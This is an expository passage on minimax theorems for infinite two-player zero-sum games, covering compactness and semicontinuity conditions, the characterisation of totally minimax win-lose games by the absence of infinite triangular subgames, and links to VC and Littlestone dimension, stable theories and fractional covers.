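In 1938, Ville extended von Neumann's theorem to continuous payoffs on compact sets. In a 1955 account of his work, published in English as *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville* (2009), he explained that his proof of the finite theorem, which used the theory of convex sets, was simple enough to extend to continuous sets of strategies. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, removed Ville's requirement that the strategy sets have a distance defined on them. He showed that certain games with any number of players have an equilibrium, and the zero-sum theorem is a special case of this result. A year later Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, required no topology on one player's set.

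In 1958, Sion's *On General Minimax Theorems* weakened the convexity condition to quasi-convexity, and Peck's *Yet Another Proof of the Minimax Theorem* gave a short proof for games in which one player's strategy set is finite, a case Peck credits to Wald.

The table puts the stronger hypothesis of each theorem on player 2's side. A space is Hausdorff if any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, as in every metric space.

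| Theorem | Player 1's set A | Player 2's set B | Payoff u | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ville | compact, with a distance | compact, with a distance | continuous on A × B | max min = min max over mixed strategies |
| Glicksberg | compact Hausdorff | compact Hausdorff | continuous on A × B | max min = min max over mixed strategies |
| Peck | any set | finite | any real function, even unbounded | sup min = min sup over mixed strategies with finite support |
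| Fan | any set, no topology | compact Hausdorff | lower semicontinuous in b, convexlike in b, concavelike in a | sup min = min sup over A and B themselves |
| Sion | convex, with a topology | convex and compact | upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in a, lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in b | sup min = min sup over A and B themselves |

Exchanging the players and reversing the sign of the payoff gives a mirror image of each theorem. Player 1 then has the compact set, the payoff must be upper semicontinuous in a, and the conclusion becomes max inf = inf max.

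"Max" or "min" in a theorem's conclusion means that the maximizing or minimizing player has an optimal strategy. In the theorems of Ville and Glicksberg both players have one, provided they may use every probability distribution on their strategy sets. *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory* (Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán, 2002) states Ville's theorem for mixed strategies with finite support, and that version guarantees only sup inf = inf sup. In the other three theorems, only player 2 is sure to have an optimal strategy. For Peck's theorem, Raghavan gives a condition under which player 1 has one too. Suppose player 2 has m pure strategies, so that each pure strategy of player 1 produces a list of m payoffs. If the set of these lists is bounded and its convex hull (the set of all weighted averages of the lists) is closed, player 1 has an optimal strategy that mixes at most m pure strategies.

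Textbook versions of Glicksberg's theorem often require only that the payoff be upper or lower semicontinuous on A × B. His 1952 paper covers only continuous payoffs. The RAND publication *Minimax Theorem for Upper and Lower Semicontinuous Payoffs* proves the semicontinuous version for compact metric spaces.

Fan's condition, convexlike, does not mention lines or averages of strategies. It requires that for any b₁ and b₂ and any weight t between 0 and 1, some single b₀ satisfies

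u(a, b₀) ≤ t·u(a, b₁) + (1 − t)·u(a, b₂) for every a.

In game terms, according to Frenk and colleagues, this means that for every mixed strategy, some pure strategy does at least as well against every opposing strategy. Concavelike is the same condition for player 1. The payoff (x − y)² is not concavelike in x, because a coin toss between 0 and 1 earns at least ¼ against every y, while any pure x earns 0 against y = x. Mixed strategies always satisfy both conditions, because a mixture of mixed strategies is itself a mixed strategy.

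Sion's theorem covers games in which the players don't randomise and the payoff is only quasi-convex. Neither it nor Fan's theorem is a special case of the other. Sion's proof is by contradiction. Suppose that A and B are compact and that some number c lies strictly between the two sides of the equality. Compactness then yields finite sets X ⊂ A and Y ⊂ B such that X contains a reply worth more than c to every weighted average of points of Y, and Y contains a reply worth less than c to every weighted average of points of X. Sion shrinks X and Y until removing any point from either would break this property. A combinatorial lemma about coverings of a simplex (the triangle and its higher-dimensional relatives) then gives an average a₀ of points of X with u(a₀, y) < c for every y in Y, and an average b₀ of points of Y with u(x, b₀) > c for every x in X. By quasi-convexity and quasi-concavity,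 these inequalities extend to all averages, so u(a₀, b₀) would be both below and above c.

Simons writes in his historical survey *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs* that mathematicians long believed such a proof had to use that lemma or Brouwer's related fixed-point theorem. In 1966 Ghouila-Houri found a proof that needs only a simple combinatorial property of convex sets.

Sion also showed by example that his semicontinuity condition cannot be weakened much. Player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, both in [0, 1]. The payoff is 0 if x < ½ and y = 0, or if x ≥ ½ and y = 1, and it is 1 otherwise. If player 1 goes first, player 2 can always reply with the endpoint that makes the payoff 0. If player 2 goes first, player 1 can always get 1. Both sets are convex and compact, and the payoff is quasi-concave in x, quasi-convex in y and lower semicontinuous in y. It is also upper semicontinuous in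 x for every y except y = 1, where it drops from 1 to 0 as x reaches ½. This single failure is enough to produce a gap of 1, the largest possible with payoffs between 0 and 1. Mixed strategies close the gap and give the game a value of ½, because the only thing that matters about player 1's choice is whether x is below ½.

### A proof when only one set is compact

Let B be compact, let the bounded payoff u be lower semicontinuous in b, and let A be any set. Player 2 may use any probability distribution on B, and player 1 uses mixed strategies with finite support. Let v be the lower value.

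1. Choose a finite set F of player 1's pure strategies and forbid the others. By the mirror image of Peck's theorem, this smaller game has a value. It is at most v, because player 1 has lost options.
2. So for every n, player 2 has a mixed strategy q with u(a, q) ≤ v + 1/n for all a in F.
3. For each a and n, let C(a, n) be the set of all q with u(a, q) ≤ v + 1/n. This set is closed, because the expected payoff is lower semicontinuous in q. Any finite number of these sets have a common member, which we find by applying step 2 to the finitely many a involved and the largest n.
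4. The distributions on B form a compact set, so by the finite intersection property all the sets C(a, n) share a member q*. It satisfies u(a, q*) ≤ v + 1/n for every a and every n, and hence u(a, q*) ≤ v for every a.

Player 2 can therefore announce q* and lose at most v, so the upper value is at most v. By weak duality it is exactly v, and q* is optimal.

Frenk and colleagues state the compactness step as a lemma and use it to show that the theorems of von Neumann, Wald, Ville, Kneser, Fan and several others are equivalent, proving each from the one before in a circle. Their proofs use only simple facts about compact sets, so these infinite theorems are no deeper than the finite one.

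This theorem assumes that player 2 can use every probability distribution on B, including continuous ones. Suppose player 2 picks a point y in [0, 1], and player 1 picks an open subset of [0, 1] with total length at most 1/10 and wins 1 if it contains y. The payoff is lower semicontinuous in y. If player 2 draws y uniformly, player 1 wins with probability at most 1/10. It follows that for any mixture of finitely many such subsets, some y is covered with probability at most 1/10, so the lower value is at most 1/10. But if player 2 can use only distributions on countably many points, player 1 can cover all of those points with intervals of total length at most 1/10 and win every time. The upper value is then 1, even though player 2's pure strategy set is compact.

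The proof uses compactness only to reduce an infinite set of opposing strategies to a finite one. Sion has a version that assumes this reduction directly and needs no topology. The minimax equality holds if, for every c above the lower value, player 2 has a finite set of replies such that each mixed strategy of player 1 earns less than c against at least one of them. The converse holds when player 2's mixed strategies have finite support. If the upper value is below c, player 2 has a mixed strategy q that keeps player 1's payoff below c against every strategy of player 1, and the pure strategies in the support of q form the required finite set.

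This explains why Guess My Number, in which player 1 wins by naming player 2's number, has a value although neither set is compact. For any c > 0, let N be larger than 1/c. Whatever distribution player 1 announces, at least one of the numbers 1 to N has probability at most 1/N < c, and player 2 can reply with that number. In the larger number game no finite set of replies is enough, since player 1 can name a number that beats all of them with probability above ½.

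### Which hypothesis fails

In the larger number game, the payoff is continuous because every function on the integers is continuous in their usual topology. Mixed strategies make the strategy sets convex. So the hypothesis that fails is compactness, and it fails for both players. If one player had a compact strategy set and the payoff stayed semicontinuous in that player's strategy, the proof above would work.

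In this game, the proof works through step 3 and then fails. Steps 1 to 3 hold with v = 0 because, when player 1 may use only the numbers 1 to N, player 2 can name N + 1 and pay nothing. The set C(a, n) contains the strategies whose total probability on the numbers 1 to a is at most 1/n. Any finite number of these sets have a common member, but no strategy belongs to all of them, because it would have to give every number probability 0.

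Since the game has no value, no compact Hausdorff topology on either player's integers can make the payoff semicontinuous in that player's choice. For example, if we declare that the sequence 2, 3, 4, … converges to 1, the integers become compact, but player 1's payoff is no longer upper semicontinuous. Against player 2's choice of 2, the numbers 2, 3, 4, … all win, but their limit, 1, loses. In general, letting more sequences converge makes compactness easier to satisfy but semicontinuity harder.

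In the Sion–Wolfe game, the strategy sets are closed intervals, so the sets of mixed strategies are compact and convex. The semicontinuity hypothesis fails, again for both players. Player 1 gains 1 if y < x or y > x + ½ and loses 1 if x < y < x + ½, and the payoff is 0 on the two lines between these regions. The payoff is not upper semicontinuous in x because of the drop at x = ½ against y = 1 described in the previous section. It is not lower semicontinuous in y because, against x = 0, player 2 earns 1 for every y strictly between 0 and ½ but 0 at y = ½.

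Changing the payoff on the two lines is enough to restore semicontinuity, and the answer then depends on the change:

- **Ties go to player 1.** The region where player 1 gains 1 now includes its boundary, so the payoff is upper semicontinuous and the game has a value. The value is 1, because y never exceeds 1 and player 1 always wins with x = 1.
- **Ties go to player 2.** The payoff is lower semicontinuous. Player 2 can toss a coin between ½ and 1, and every x loses to at least one of them, so the expected payoff is at most 0. Player 1 can toss a coin between 0 and 1, and no y beats both, so it is at least 0. The value is 0.

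The original game has ties worth 0, and its lower and upper values, 1/3 and 3/7, lie between these two answers.

### Adding an infinite number

The obvious way to make the integers compact is to let both players in the larger number game also name ∞, which beats every finite number. The enlarged set {1, 2, 3, …, ∞} is compact if we let the sequence 1, 2, 3, … converge to ∞.

Suppose that player 1 receives θ, a number between 0 and 1, when both players name ∞. Player 1 can guarantee at least θ by naming ∞, and player 2 can hold the payoff to at most θ by doing the same, so the value is θ. In particular, the value is 1 if ties go to player 1 and 0 if ties go to player 2.

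The hypotheses of the one-sided theorem now hold on both sides. Against a finite number, player 1 gets 1 by naming any large enough number or ∞. Against ∞, player 1 gets 0 from every finite number and θ from ∞, which is a jump in the permitted direction. The same check works for player 2. The payoff is still not continuous on pairs of strategies. If both players name n, with ties going to player 1, the payoff is 1 for every n, and if player 2 names n + 1 instead, it is 0. Both sequences of pairs converge to (∞, ∞), so no θ makes the payoff continuous there, and the theorems of Ville and Glicksberg do not apply.

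Compactifying the game by adding ∞ for both players removes the advantage of choosing last, which caused the gap of 1 in the game on the finite numbers. The outcome now depends entirely on the payoff when both players choose ∞, whereas the tie rule made no difference in the original game. Adding ∞ for only one player also gives the game a value, but that player then always wins, so the value is 1 if we add it for player 1 and 0 if we add it for player 2.

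### Restricting one player to spread-out strategies

We can also keep the payoff as it is and restrict the strategies. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* mentions a theorem of this sort that T. Parthasarathy proved in 1970 for games on the unit square. In this theorem, one player must use an absolutely continuous distribution, which has a density and therefore gives probability 0 to every set of length zero, including every single point.

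Suppose the payoff u(x, y) is bounded and is continuous except possibly on finitely many curves y = φ₁(x), …, y = φₖ(x), where each φ is a continuous function. Let player 1 use any probability distribution p on [0, 1] and let player 2 use only absolutely continuous distributions q. Then

max over p of inf over q of u(p, q) = inf over q of max over p of u(p, q).

The result follows from the one-sided theorem. For a fixed x, the payoff can jump only at the points φ₁(x), …, φₖ(x), and q gives these points probability 0, so the expected payoff u(x, q) is continuous in x. Player 1's distributions form a compact set, and player 2's form a convex set that needs no topology, so Fan's theorem applies with the players' roles swapped. Player 1 therefore has an optimal strategy, but player 2 may have only near-optimal ones.

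The Sion–Wolfe payoff jumps only on the lines y = x and y = x + ½, so it satisfies the hypotheses. If player 2 is the restricted player, the value is 1, because player 1 can choose x = 1 and win unless y is exactly 1, which now has probability 0. The restriction is severe because player 2's optimal strategy in the original game places probability 4/7 on y = 1.

If player 1 is the restricted player, the value is 0. Player 2 again picks ½ or 1 with equal probability. Every x other than 0, ½ and 1 loses to one of these and beats the other, and player 1 picks those three points with probability 0, so player 1 averages exactly 0. Player 1 can also guarantee at least 0 by choosing the bottom or top tenth of the interval with equal probability and drawing x uniformly from it. Any y below 0.6 loses to the top tenth and any other y loses to the bottom tenth, so player 2 can at best break even.

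These are the same two values, 1 and 0, that came from giving the ties to one player. Parthasarathy's theorem guarantees a value, but in this game the value depends on which player is restricted.

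## A condition without topology: no infinite triangle

The theorems of the previous section need a topology on at least one player's strategies, and a set of hypotheses often has no natural one. For win-lose games, in which every outcome is a win (payoff 1) or a loss (payoff 0) for player 1, a condition on the payoff matrix alone guarantees a value. The payoff matrix of the larger number game is an infinite triangle of ones and zeros, and every win-lose game without a value contains a copy of this triangle.

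### The theorem

An infinite triangular subgame consists of pure strategies s₁, s₂, … of player 1 and t₁, t₂, … of player 2 such that sᵢ beats tⱼ exactly when i ≥ j. These strategies may lie anywhere in the matrix and in any order. It does not matter whether player 1 wins or loses when i = j, because if we drop t₁ and renumber the remaining tⱼ, player 1 wins exactly when i > j.

Each pure strategy of player 1 gives a row of zeros and ones, which is a function on player 2's strategies. The VC dimension of the game is the VC dimension of this class of functions. Using columns instead of rows can give a different number, but a 1983 result of Assouad implies that the two are either both finite or both infinite.

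A 0/1 game is totally minimax if the minimax equality holds in every subgame. Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2021 that a 0/1 game of finite VC dimension is totally minimax exactly when it has no infinite triangular subgame. This remains true if both players may use only mixed strategies with finite support. Holzman extended the characterisation to all 0/1 games in a 2023 preprint, published in 2025.

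One direction is immediate, since a game that contains the triangle has a subgame without a value. The other is surprising because it holds for gaps of any size. If the lower and upper values of a 0/1 game differ by 0.001, the game contains a copy of the larger number game as a subgame, where the two values differ by 1.

In the previous section's game, player 1 tries to cover player 2's point in [0, 1] with an open set of total length at most 1/10. The game has a gap when player 2 may use only distributions on countably many points, so it must contain a triangle. To find one, let tⱼ be the point 1/j, and let sᵢ be a union of tiny intervals around 1, ½, …, 1/i that miss all the other points 1/j.

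### Why the condition concerns all subgames

A game may contain a triangle and still have a value. If player 2 may also name ∞ in the larger number game, player 2 always wins and the value is 0, but the triangle is still there among the finite numbers. Adding a column of zeros to any 0/1 game also gives it the value 0, so no forbidden pattern in the matrix can separate the games that have a value from those that don't. Holzman gives this as the reason for characterising the games that keep the minimax equality however many strategies we delete.

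Learning theory needs the equality in this stronger form. Hanneke and colleagues apply their theorem to games in which the adversary may pick only from a set S of labelled instances, and S changes as their learning algorithm runs. A value that depended on one particular instance would be useless if S excluded that instance.

### From a gap to a triangle

Suppose a game has finite VC dimension and its lower value α is smaller than its upper value β. The 2021 proof builds a triangle in five steps.

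1. The players take turns announcing mixed strategies q₁, p₁, q₂, p₂ and so on, where player 2 announces the q's and starts with any pure strategy. Each new strategy has to do well against all the pure strategies that the opponent has used so far. There are only finitely many of these, so a game with one side restricted to them has a value. If we restrict player 1, the value is at most α, because player 1 has lost options. Player 2 can therefore hold player 1 to at most α against everything player 1 has used. For the same reason, player 1 can earn at least β against everything player 2 has used.
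2. At each turn, the player replaces the chosen mixed strategy with a uniform distribution over m pure strategies drawn from it, with repeats allowed. By a standard sampling theorem for classes of finite VC dimension, some such draw changes the expected payoff by at most (β − α)/3 against every opposing pure strategy. The number m depends only on the VC dimensions and the gap, so the same m works at every turn. Each p now earns at least (α + 2β)/3 against player 2's earlier strategies, and each q holds player 1 to at most (2α + β)/3 against player 1's earlier strategies.
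3. For any two rounds i < j, write down two m-by-m tables of payoffs. Table L ("player 1 later") matches the m entries of pⱼ against those of qᵢ, and table E ("player 1 earlier") matches the entries of pᵢ against those of qⱼ. The tables hold only zeros and ones, so there are at most 2^(2m²) possible pairs of tables. The infinite Ramsey theorem states that if we give every pair of members of an infinite set one of finitely many colours, some infinite subset has all its pairs in the same colour. With the pair of tables as the colour, we get infinitely many rounds in which every i < j produces the same L and the same E.
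4. The average of all the cells in L is at least (α + 2β)/3, and the average in E is at most (2α + β)/3, which is smaller. Some position, say row k and column l, must therefore hold 1 in L and 0 in E.
5. In each of the chosen rounds, take the k-th entry of p for player 1 and the l-th entry of q for player 2. Player 1 wins if their entry comes from a later round than player 2's, and loses if it comes from an earlier one. To avoid comparing entries from the same round, take player 2's entries from the first, third, fifth and later odd-numbered chosen rounds, and player 1's from the even-numbered ones. Then sᵢ beats tⱼ exactly when i ≥ j.

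Every strategy in the construction has finite support, so a gap between the values for finite-support strategies also produces a triangle, which is why finite support is enough in the theorem.

We can follow the steps in the two-chain game, where player 1 picks one of the copies C₁ and C₂ of the positive integers and a number n, and beats the first n elements of that copy and the n-th element of the other. Let player 2 open with element 1 of C₁. Player 1 replies with n = 2 and a fair coin toss between the copies, which wins half the time. Player 2 moves to element 3 of C₁, which neither of player 1's two strategies beats. Player 1 replies with n = 4 and another coin toss, player 2 picks element 5, and so on. Each time, choosing C₁ beats all the elements player 2 has already played and none of the later ones, while choosing C₂ beats none of them. So the position that holds 1 in L and 0 in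 E is the choice of C₁, and the triangle consists of player 1's strategies (C₁, 2), (C₁, 4), (C₁, 6), … against the elements 1, 3, 5, … of C₁. The gap is ½ in the whole game, where player 2 can mix elements of both copies, and 1 in the subgame, where player 2 has only elements of C₁.

The VC condition matters only in step 2. Without it, the players might need ever longer lists, so there would be infinitely many possible tables and Ramsey's theorem would not apply.

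### A sufficient condition for a single game

Holzman's proof takes a different route, through a result about single games. Suppose that both players have countably many pure strategies. Holzman's condition is equivalent to requiring, for every set A of player 2's pure strategies, that if for each finite subset of A player 1 has a pure strategy that beats every strategy in it, then player 1 has one pure strategy that beats all of A. (Holzman states the condition in terms of unions of increasing chains of sets.) If it holds, the game has a value and player 1 has an optimal mixed strategy.

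In the larger number game, the condition fails for the set of all positive integers. Player 1 can beat any finite set of numbers by naming its largest member, but would need ∞ to beat them all. In the two-chain game, the condition fails for C₁. It holds in Guess My Number, where player 1 wins only by naming player 2's number. No pure strategy beats two numbers at once, so only sets with at most one element satisfy the "if" part, and player 1 can beat those.

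The proof takes a limit of finite games. Let vₙ be the value when player 2 may use only the first n pure strategies. Player 2 gains options as n grows, so vₙ never increases and approaches some limit v. Player 2 can hold player 1 to vₙ in the full game by using the optimal strategy from the n-th restricted game, so the upper value is at most v.

We still need a strategy for player 1 that guarantees v. Let pₙ be optimal for player 1 in the n-th restricted game. Each row of the matrix is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. The set of all such sequences is compact if convergence means that each position eventually stops changing, so some subsequence of the pₙ converges to a probability distribution P over sequences. For every t, a sequence drawn from P has a 1 in position t with probability at least v.

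P may draw limit sequences that are not rows of the matrix. Let A be the set of positions where such a sequence is 1. For every finite subset of A, some row is 1 on that whole subset, so by the condition player 1 has a pure strategy that beats all of A. By playing this strategy whenever P draws the sequence, player 1 wins with probability at least v against every t.

The condition isn't necessary for a game to have a value. If player 2 can also choose ∞ in the larger number game, the condition still fails for the set of finite numbers, but the value is 0. The condition treats the two players differently, and this game satisfies the version with the players exchanged, because ∞ beats all of player 1's strategies.

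### Removing the VC condition

The published version of Holzman's paper includes a game that has no infinite triangle but has infinite VC dimension, so the 2021 theorem does not cover it. Its columns are divided into blocks of size 1, 2, 3, and so on. In the block of size j, the first 2^j − 1 rows contain every pattern of zeros and ones except all zeros, and every later row is all zeros. The rows therefore realise all 2^j patterns on each block, so the VC dimension is infinite. The game has no infinite triangle because each of its columns contains only finitely many ones, while every column of an infinite triangle contains infinitely many.

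For triangle-free games in general, Holzman again takes the limit distribution P over sequences. Player 1 may have no pure strategy that does as well as a given limit sequence, but can imitate the sequence with a mixed strategy. Suppose each player names a positive integer and player 1 wins if the numbers differ. The rows 0111…, 1011…, 1101… and so on converge to 1111…, which would always win. Player 1 has no such pure strategy, but a uniform draw from 1 to N wins with probability at least 1 − 1/N against every number.

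The rows of the larger number game, 1000…, 1100…, 1110… and so on, also converge to 1111…, but no mixed strategy of player 1 imitates this limit row. The two games differ because the larger number game contains an infinite triangle and the other does not, as the following argument shows.

Take a sequence of rows that converges to a limit, let A be the set of columns where the limit is 1, and consider the subgame with only those rows and columns. Each column in A contains only finitely many zeros, because its entries are eventually all 1. So each of player 2's pure strategies beats only finitely many of player 1's. We want to show that if there is no triangle, the subgame has value 1. This is easier to describe with the players exchanged. The claim is then that if each pure strategy of player 1 beats only finitely many of player 2's infinitely many strategies, and there is no triangle, the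 value is 0.

As explained earlier, the lower value of such a game is 0. If the upper value were positive, the sufficient condition for a single game would fail. There would then be an infinite set A such that player 1 can beat every finite part of A with one pure strategy but cannot beat the whole. We can use A to build a triangle. We pick t₁ from A and an s₁ that beats it, then t₂ from A outside the finite set that s₁ beats, and an s₂ that beats both t₁ and t₂. We pick t₃ from A outside the finite sets that s₁ and s₂ beat, and continue in the same way. Each sᵢ beats tⱼ exactly when i ≥ j, so the game contains a triangle, contrary to assumption.

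Player 1 can therefore imitate every limit sequence with an error of at most ε. If player 1 draws a sequence from P and plays its imitation, player 1 wins with probability at least v(1 − ε) against every pure strategy of player 2. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the lower value is at least v, and the game has value v.

This covers games with countably many strategies. For larger games, Holzman reuses the alternating construction of Hanneke and colleagues without the sampling step. If a game has a gap, the players' successive optimal replies use only countably many pure strategies, and the subgame on those strategies has a gap at least as large. By the countable case, that subgame contains a triangle.

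This proof and the topological theorems of the previous section both rely on compactness. The topological theorems assume that a player's own strategy set is compact. Holzman instead uses the set of all sequences of zeros and ones, which is compact for every game, and then has to show that player 1 can do nearly as well with actual strategies as with the limits.

### Counting ones and zeros

It may be hard to tell whether a matrix contains an infinite triangle. Holzman lists four simple counting conditions, each of which rules one out. The rows are Player 1's strategies.

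| Entries | In an infinite triangle | Enough to rule a triangle out |
|---|---|---|
| Ones in each row | finitely many, but without a common bound | at most some fixed number |
| Zeros in each row | infinitely many | finitely many |
| Ones in each column | infinitely many | finitely many |
| Zeros in each column | finitely many, but without a common bound | at most some fixed number |

Any one of the four conditions is sufficient, even if finitely many rows or columns violate it. Guess My Number has a single 1 in each row, so it is totally minimax. The fixed bound in the top line is necessary, because every row of the larger number game also has finitely many 1s, yet the minimax theorem fails for that game.

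The direction of the triangle matters as well. Suppose the smaller number wins, with ties going to player 1. The matrix is again half ones and half zeros, split along the diagonal, but now each row has only finitely many zeros. The game is therefore totally minimax. Every set of positive integers has a smallest member, so in any subgame the player with the smallest available number wins by naming it. This argument fails for the larger number game because an infinite set of positive integers has no largest member.

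### Thresholds and the Littlestone dimension

Suppose the prediction game of a hypothesis class, in which player 1 wins if player 2's hypothesis mislabels the instance, contains an infinite triangle of labelled instances (xᵢ, yᵢ) and hypotheses hⱼ. Infinitely many of the labels yᵢ are equal, so we can keep only those instances and the hypotheses with the same indices, and renumber. If the common label is 0, then hⱼ(xᵢ) = 1 exactly when i ≥ j, so the hypotheses are thresholds on the sequence x₁, x₂, …. If the common label is 1, they are thresholds with the two labels exchanged.

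Either way, the class contains an infinite chain of thresholds. Binary search turns any 2^d of them into a tree of depth d, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. So if a class has finite Littlestone dimension, its prediction game has no infinite triangle and is totally minimax. Hanneke and colleagues needed this case for their work on online learning. Holzman points out that his stronger theorem adds nothing in this case, because the VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension and the VC condition therefore holds automatically.

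Finite VC dimension alone does not guarantee the minimax equality. The integer thresholds have VC dimension 1, but their prediction game has lower value ½ and upper value 1.

The converse fails, because the equality can hold in every subgame even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran proved in 2019, following earlier work in logic by Saharon Shelah, that the Littlestone dimension is finite exactly when the threshold chains in the class have bounded length. But a class can contain a chain of every finite length, and so have infinite Littlestone dimension, without containing an infinite chain.

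One such class has a separate block of n instances x₁, …, xₙ for each n. Each block has n hypotheses h₁, …, hₙ, where hⱼ equals 1 at xᵢ if i ≥ j and 0 at every other instance, including those in other blocks. The payoff matrix then contains finite triangles of every size, and triangles from different blocks share no row or column.

- **The Littlestone dimension is infinite.** Block 2^d contains 2^d thresholds, which give a tree of depth d. An adversary who stays inside this block can make a deterministic learner err d times in a row.
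- **There is no infinite triangle.** We saw that an infinite triangle would give an infinite chain of thresholds. If the common label were 0, each hypothesis in the chain would equal 1 at infinitely many instances. If it were 1, then infinitely many hypotheses would equal 1 at the instance x₁. Neither is possible here, because each hypothesis equals 1 at no more than n instances, and at most n hypotheses equal 1 at any instance in block n.

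By the theorem, the prediction game for this class is totally minimax even though the class is not learnable online. To check the value directly, let the adversary draw a block uniformly from 1 to N and present one of its instances with label 1. Any hypothesis equals 1 in only one block, so it errs with probability at least 1 − 1/N. Since N is arbitrary and payoffs cannot exceed 1, the lower and upper values are both 1. The equality holds, but the learner learns from it only that every randomised hypothesis does badly against some labelled instance.

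This poor value does not depend on the infinite Littlestone dimension. The singletons over the natural numbers, each equal to 1 at a single number, have Littlestone dimension 1, and their prediction game also has value 1. The adversary draws a number uniformly from 1 to N and labels it 1.

If block n contains all 2^n patterns of labels instead of n thresholds, the VC dimension becomes infinite too. There is still no infinite triangle, because each hypothesis equals 1 at only finitely many instances and only finitely many hypotheses equal 1 at any given instance.

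| Class | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Equality in every subgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singletons over the natural numbers | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Thresholds on the integers | 1 | infinite | no |
| Separate finite triangles of every size | 1 | infinite | yes |
| Separate blocks with all patterns | infinite | infinite | yes |

Finite Littlestone dimension is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the minimax equality to hold in every subgame, and finite VC dimension is neither sufficient nor necessary. A class of infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long finite chains of thresholds, and the equality holds in every subgame exactly when the class contains no infinite chain.

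### Payoffs between 0 and 1

Learners often predict numbers instead of yes-or-no labels, which makes their losses real-valued. The real-valued analogue of the VC dimension is the fat-shattering dimension, which depends on a scale α. It is the largest number of points for which we can choose a level at each point so that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some function in the class matches the pattern and differs from the level by at least α/2 at every point. The sequential fat-shattering dimension, the real-valued analogue of the Littlestone dimension, uses a binary tree of points instead of a list.

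*Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (Daskalakis and Golowich, 2022) extended the 2021 theorem to payoffs between 0 and 1. Its version requires triangles to have a margin, because payoffs that differ only slightly across the diagonal cannot cause a large gap. An infinite triangle with margin α and tightness β consists of two sequences of pure strategies, s₁, s₂, … and t₁, t₂, …, and two levels at least α apart. The payoff of sᵢ against tⱼ is within β of the higher level when i > j and within β of the lower level when i ≤ j. A triangle in a 0/1 game has margin 1 and tightness 0.

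Suppose a game has finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale. Daskalakis and Golowich prove that it is totally minimax exactly when, for every α > 0, it has no infinite triangle with margin α and tightness α/C, where C > 2 is a fixed constant.

If there is such a triangle, the first mover in that subgame does no better than the wrong level, up to the tightness, so the gap is at least α − 2α/C, which is positive. The proof of the other direction rounds every payoff to a grid of width α/C. The small payoff tables then again have finitely many possible contents, so the Ramsey argument still works. A game without an infinite triangle of margin α therefore has a gap of at most 4α. If a game has no infinite triangle of any positive margin, its gap is 0.

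They also prove that the minimax equality holds for all games that are learnable online, meaning those whose sequential fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale, and that finite-support strategies are enough. The reason is the same as for 0/1 classes. A chain of d thresholds with margin α and tightness β gives a tree of depth about log₂ d at scale α − 2β, so an infinite chain would make the sequential dimension infinite at that scale.

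According to Holzman, Hanneke showed in 2023 that the fat-shattering condition is also unnecessary. A game with bounded payoffs fails to be totally minimax exactly when, for some numbers c < d, it has an infinite triangle in which every entry above the diagonal is at most c and every entry below it is at least d.

The strict inequality matters. Suppose that the larger number wins, with ties going to player 1, but player 2 pays only 1/t after losing with the number t. Any infinite triangle in this game would use infinitely many values of t, so the entries below the diagonal would include numbers arbitrarily close to 0. The entries above the diagonal are 0, so there is no strict separation. The game has the value 0, since player 2 can name a huge number and lose almost nothing. In the Sion–Wolfe game, if both players choose from the points ½ − 1/n, the payoff is 1 below the diagonal and −1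 above it. This separation is as wide as the payoffs allow, which fits the game's lack of a value.

Hanneke's version also covers games whose payoff u is continuous on two compact sets of real numbers. In any infinite triangle, we could pass to a subsequence along which the sᵢ converge to some s and the tⱼ to some t. The payoffs u(sᵢ, tⱼ) would then approach u(s, t) both above and below the diagonal, which rules out a strict separation. So these games are totally minimax, even when we restrict the players to subsets that are not compact, such as the rational numbers in an interval.

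Semicontinuity on compact strategy sets guarantees a value, but the value may depend on a few strategies at the limit. For example, the larger number game has a value by semicontinuity when ∞ is added for both players, and loses it when ∞ is deleted. With continuity on compact sets, the minimax equality still holds after any strategies are deleted.

### Stable theories and fractional covers

The infinite triangle also appears in logic. A formula φ(a; b), interpreted in a structure, defines a game in which player 1 picks a, player 2 picks b, and player 1 wins if φ(a; b) is true. For the formula "a ≥ b" on the rational numbers, the subgame on the positive integers is the larger number game. Shelah defined a theory as stable if none of its formulas produces an infinite triangle in any structure that satisfies the theory. Holzman's theorem therefore implies that a theory is stable exactly when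 all of its games are totally minimax.

The phrase "in any structure" removes the distinction between arbitrarily large finite triangles and infinite ones. If a formula produces triangles of every finite size in one structure, then by the compactness theorem of logic it produces an infinite triangle in some structure that satisfies the same theory. The class of separate finite triangles therefore corresponds to an unstable formula, even though the class's own prediction game is totally minimax.

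Another application concerns hypergraphs, which consist of a set of vertices and a collection of its subsets, called edges. A fractional cover puts non-negative weights on the vertices so that the weights in each edge sum to at least 1. A fractional matching puts non-negative weights on the edges so that the weights of the edges containing any given vertex sum to at most 1. In a finite hypergraph, the smallest total weight of a cover equals the largest total weight of a matching.

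This is the minimax theorem in another form. Suppose player 1 picks a vertex, player 2 picks an edge, and player 1 wins if the edge contains the vertex. Dividing the weights of a cover by their total w gives player 1 a mixed strategy that wins with probability at least 1/w against every edge. The lower value is therefore 1 divided by the infimum of the total weights of covers, and similarly the upper value is 1 divided by the supremum of the total weights of matchings.

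In an infinite hypergraph, the two totals can differ. Let the vertices be the positive integers, and let the edges be the sets {j, j + 1, j + 2, …} for each j. Vertex v lies in edges 1 to v, so a matching gives those edges total weight at most 1. This holds for every v, so no matching has total weight above 1. A cover must put weight at least 1 on every edge, however large j is, so its total weight is infinite. The corresponding game is the larger number game, with lower value 1/∞ = 0 and upper value 1. Holzman proves that the two totals are equal in a hypergraph, and in every hypergraph we get from it by deleting vertices and edges, exactly when the original contains no copy of this example.

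## Allowing finitely additive strategies

The compactness proof of the minimax equality fails for the larger number game because no ordinary mixed strategy gives every positive integer probability 0. Such a strategy exists if probabilities need only add up over finitely many disjoint sets, and each player's set of strategies is then compact in every game.

### A random integer

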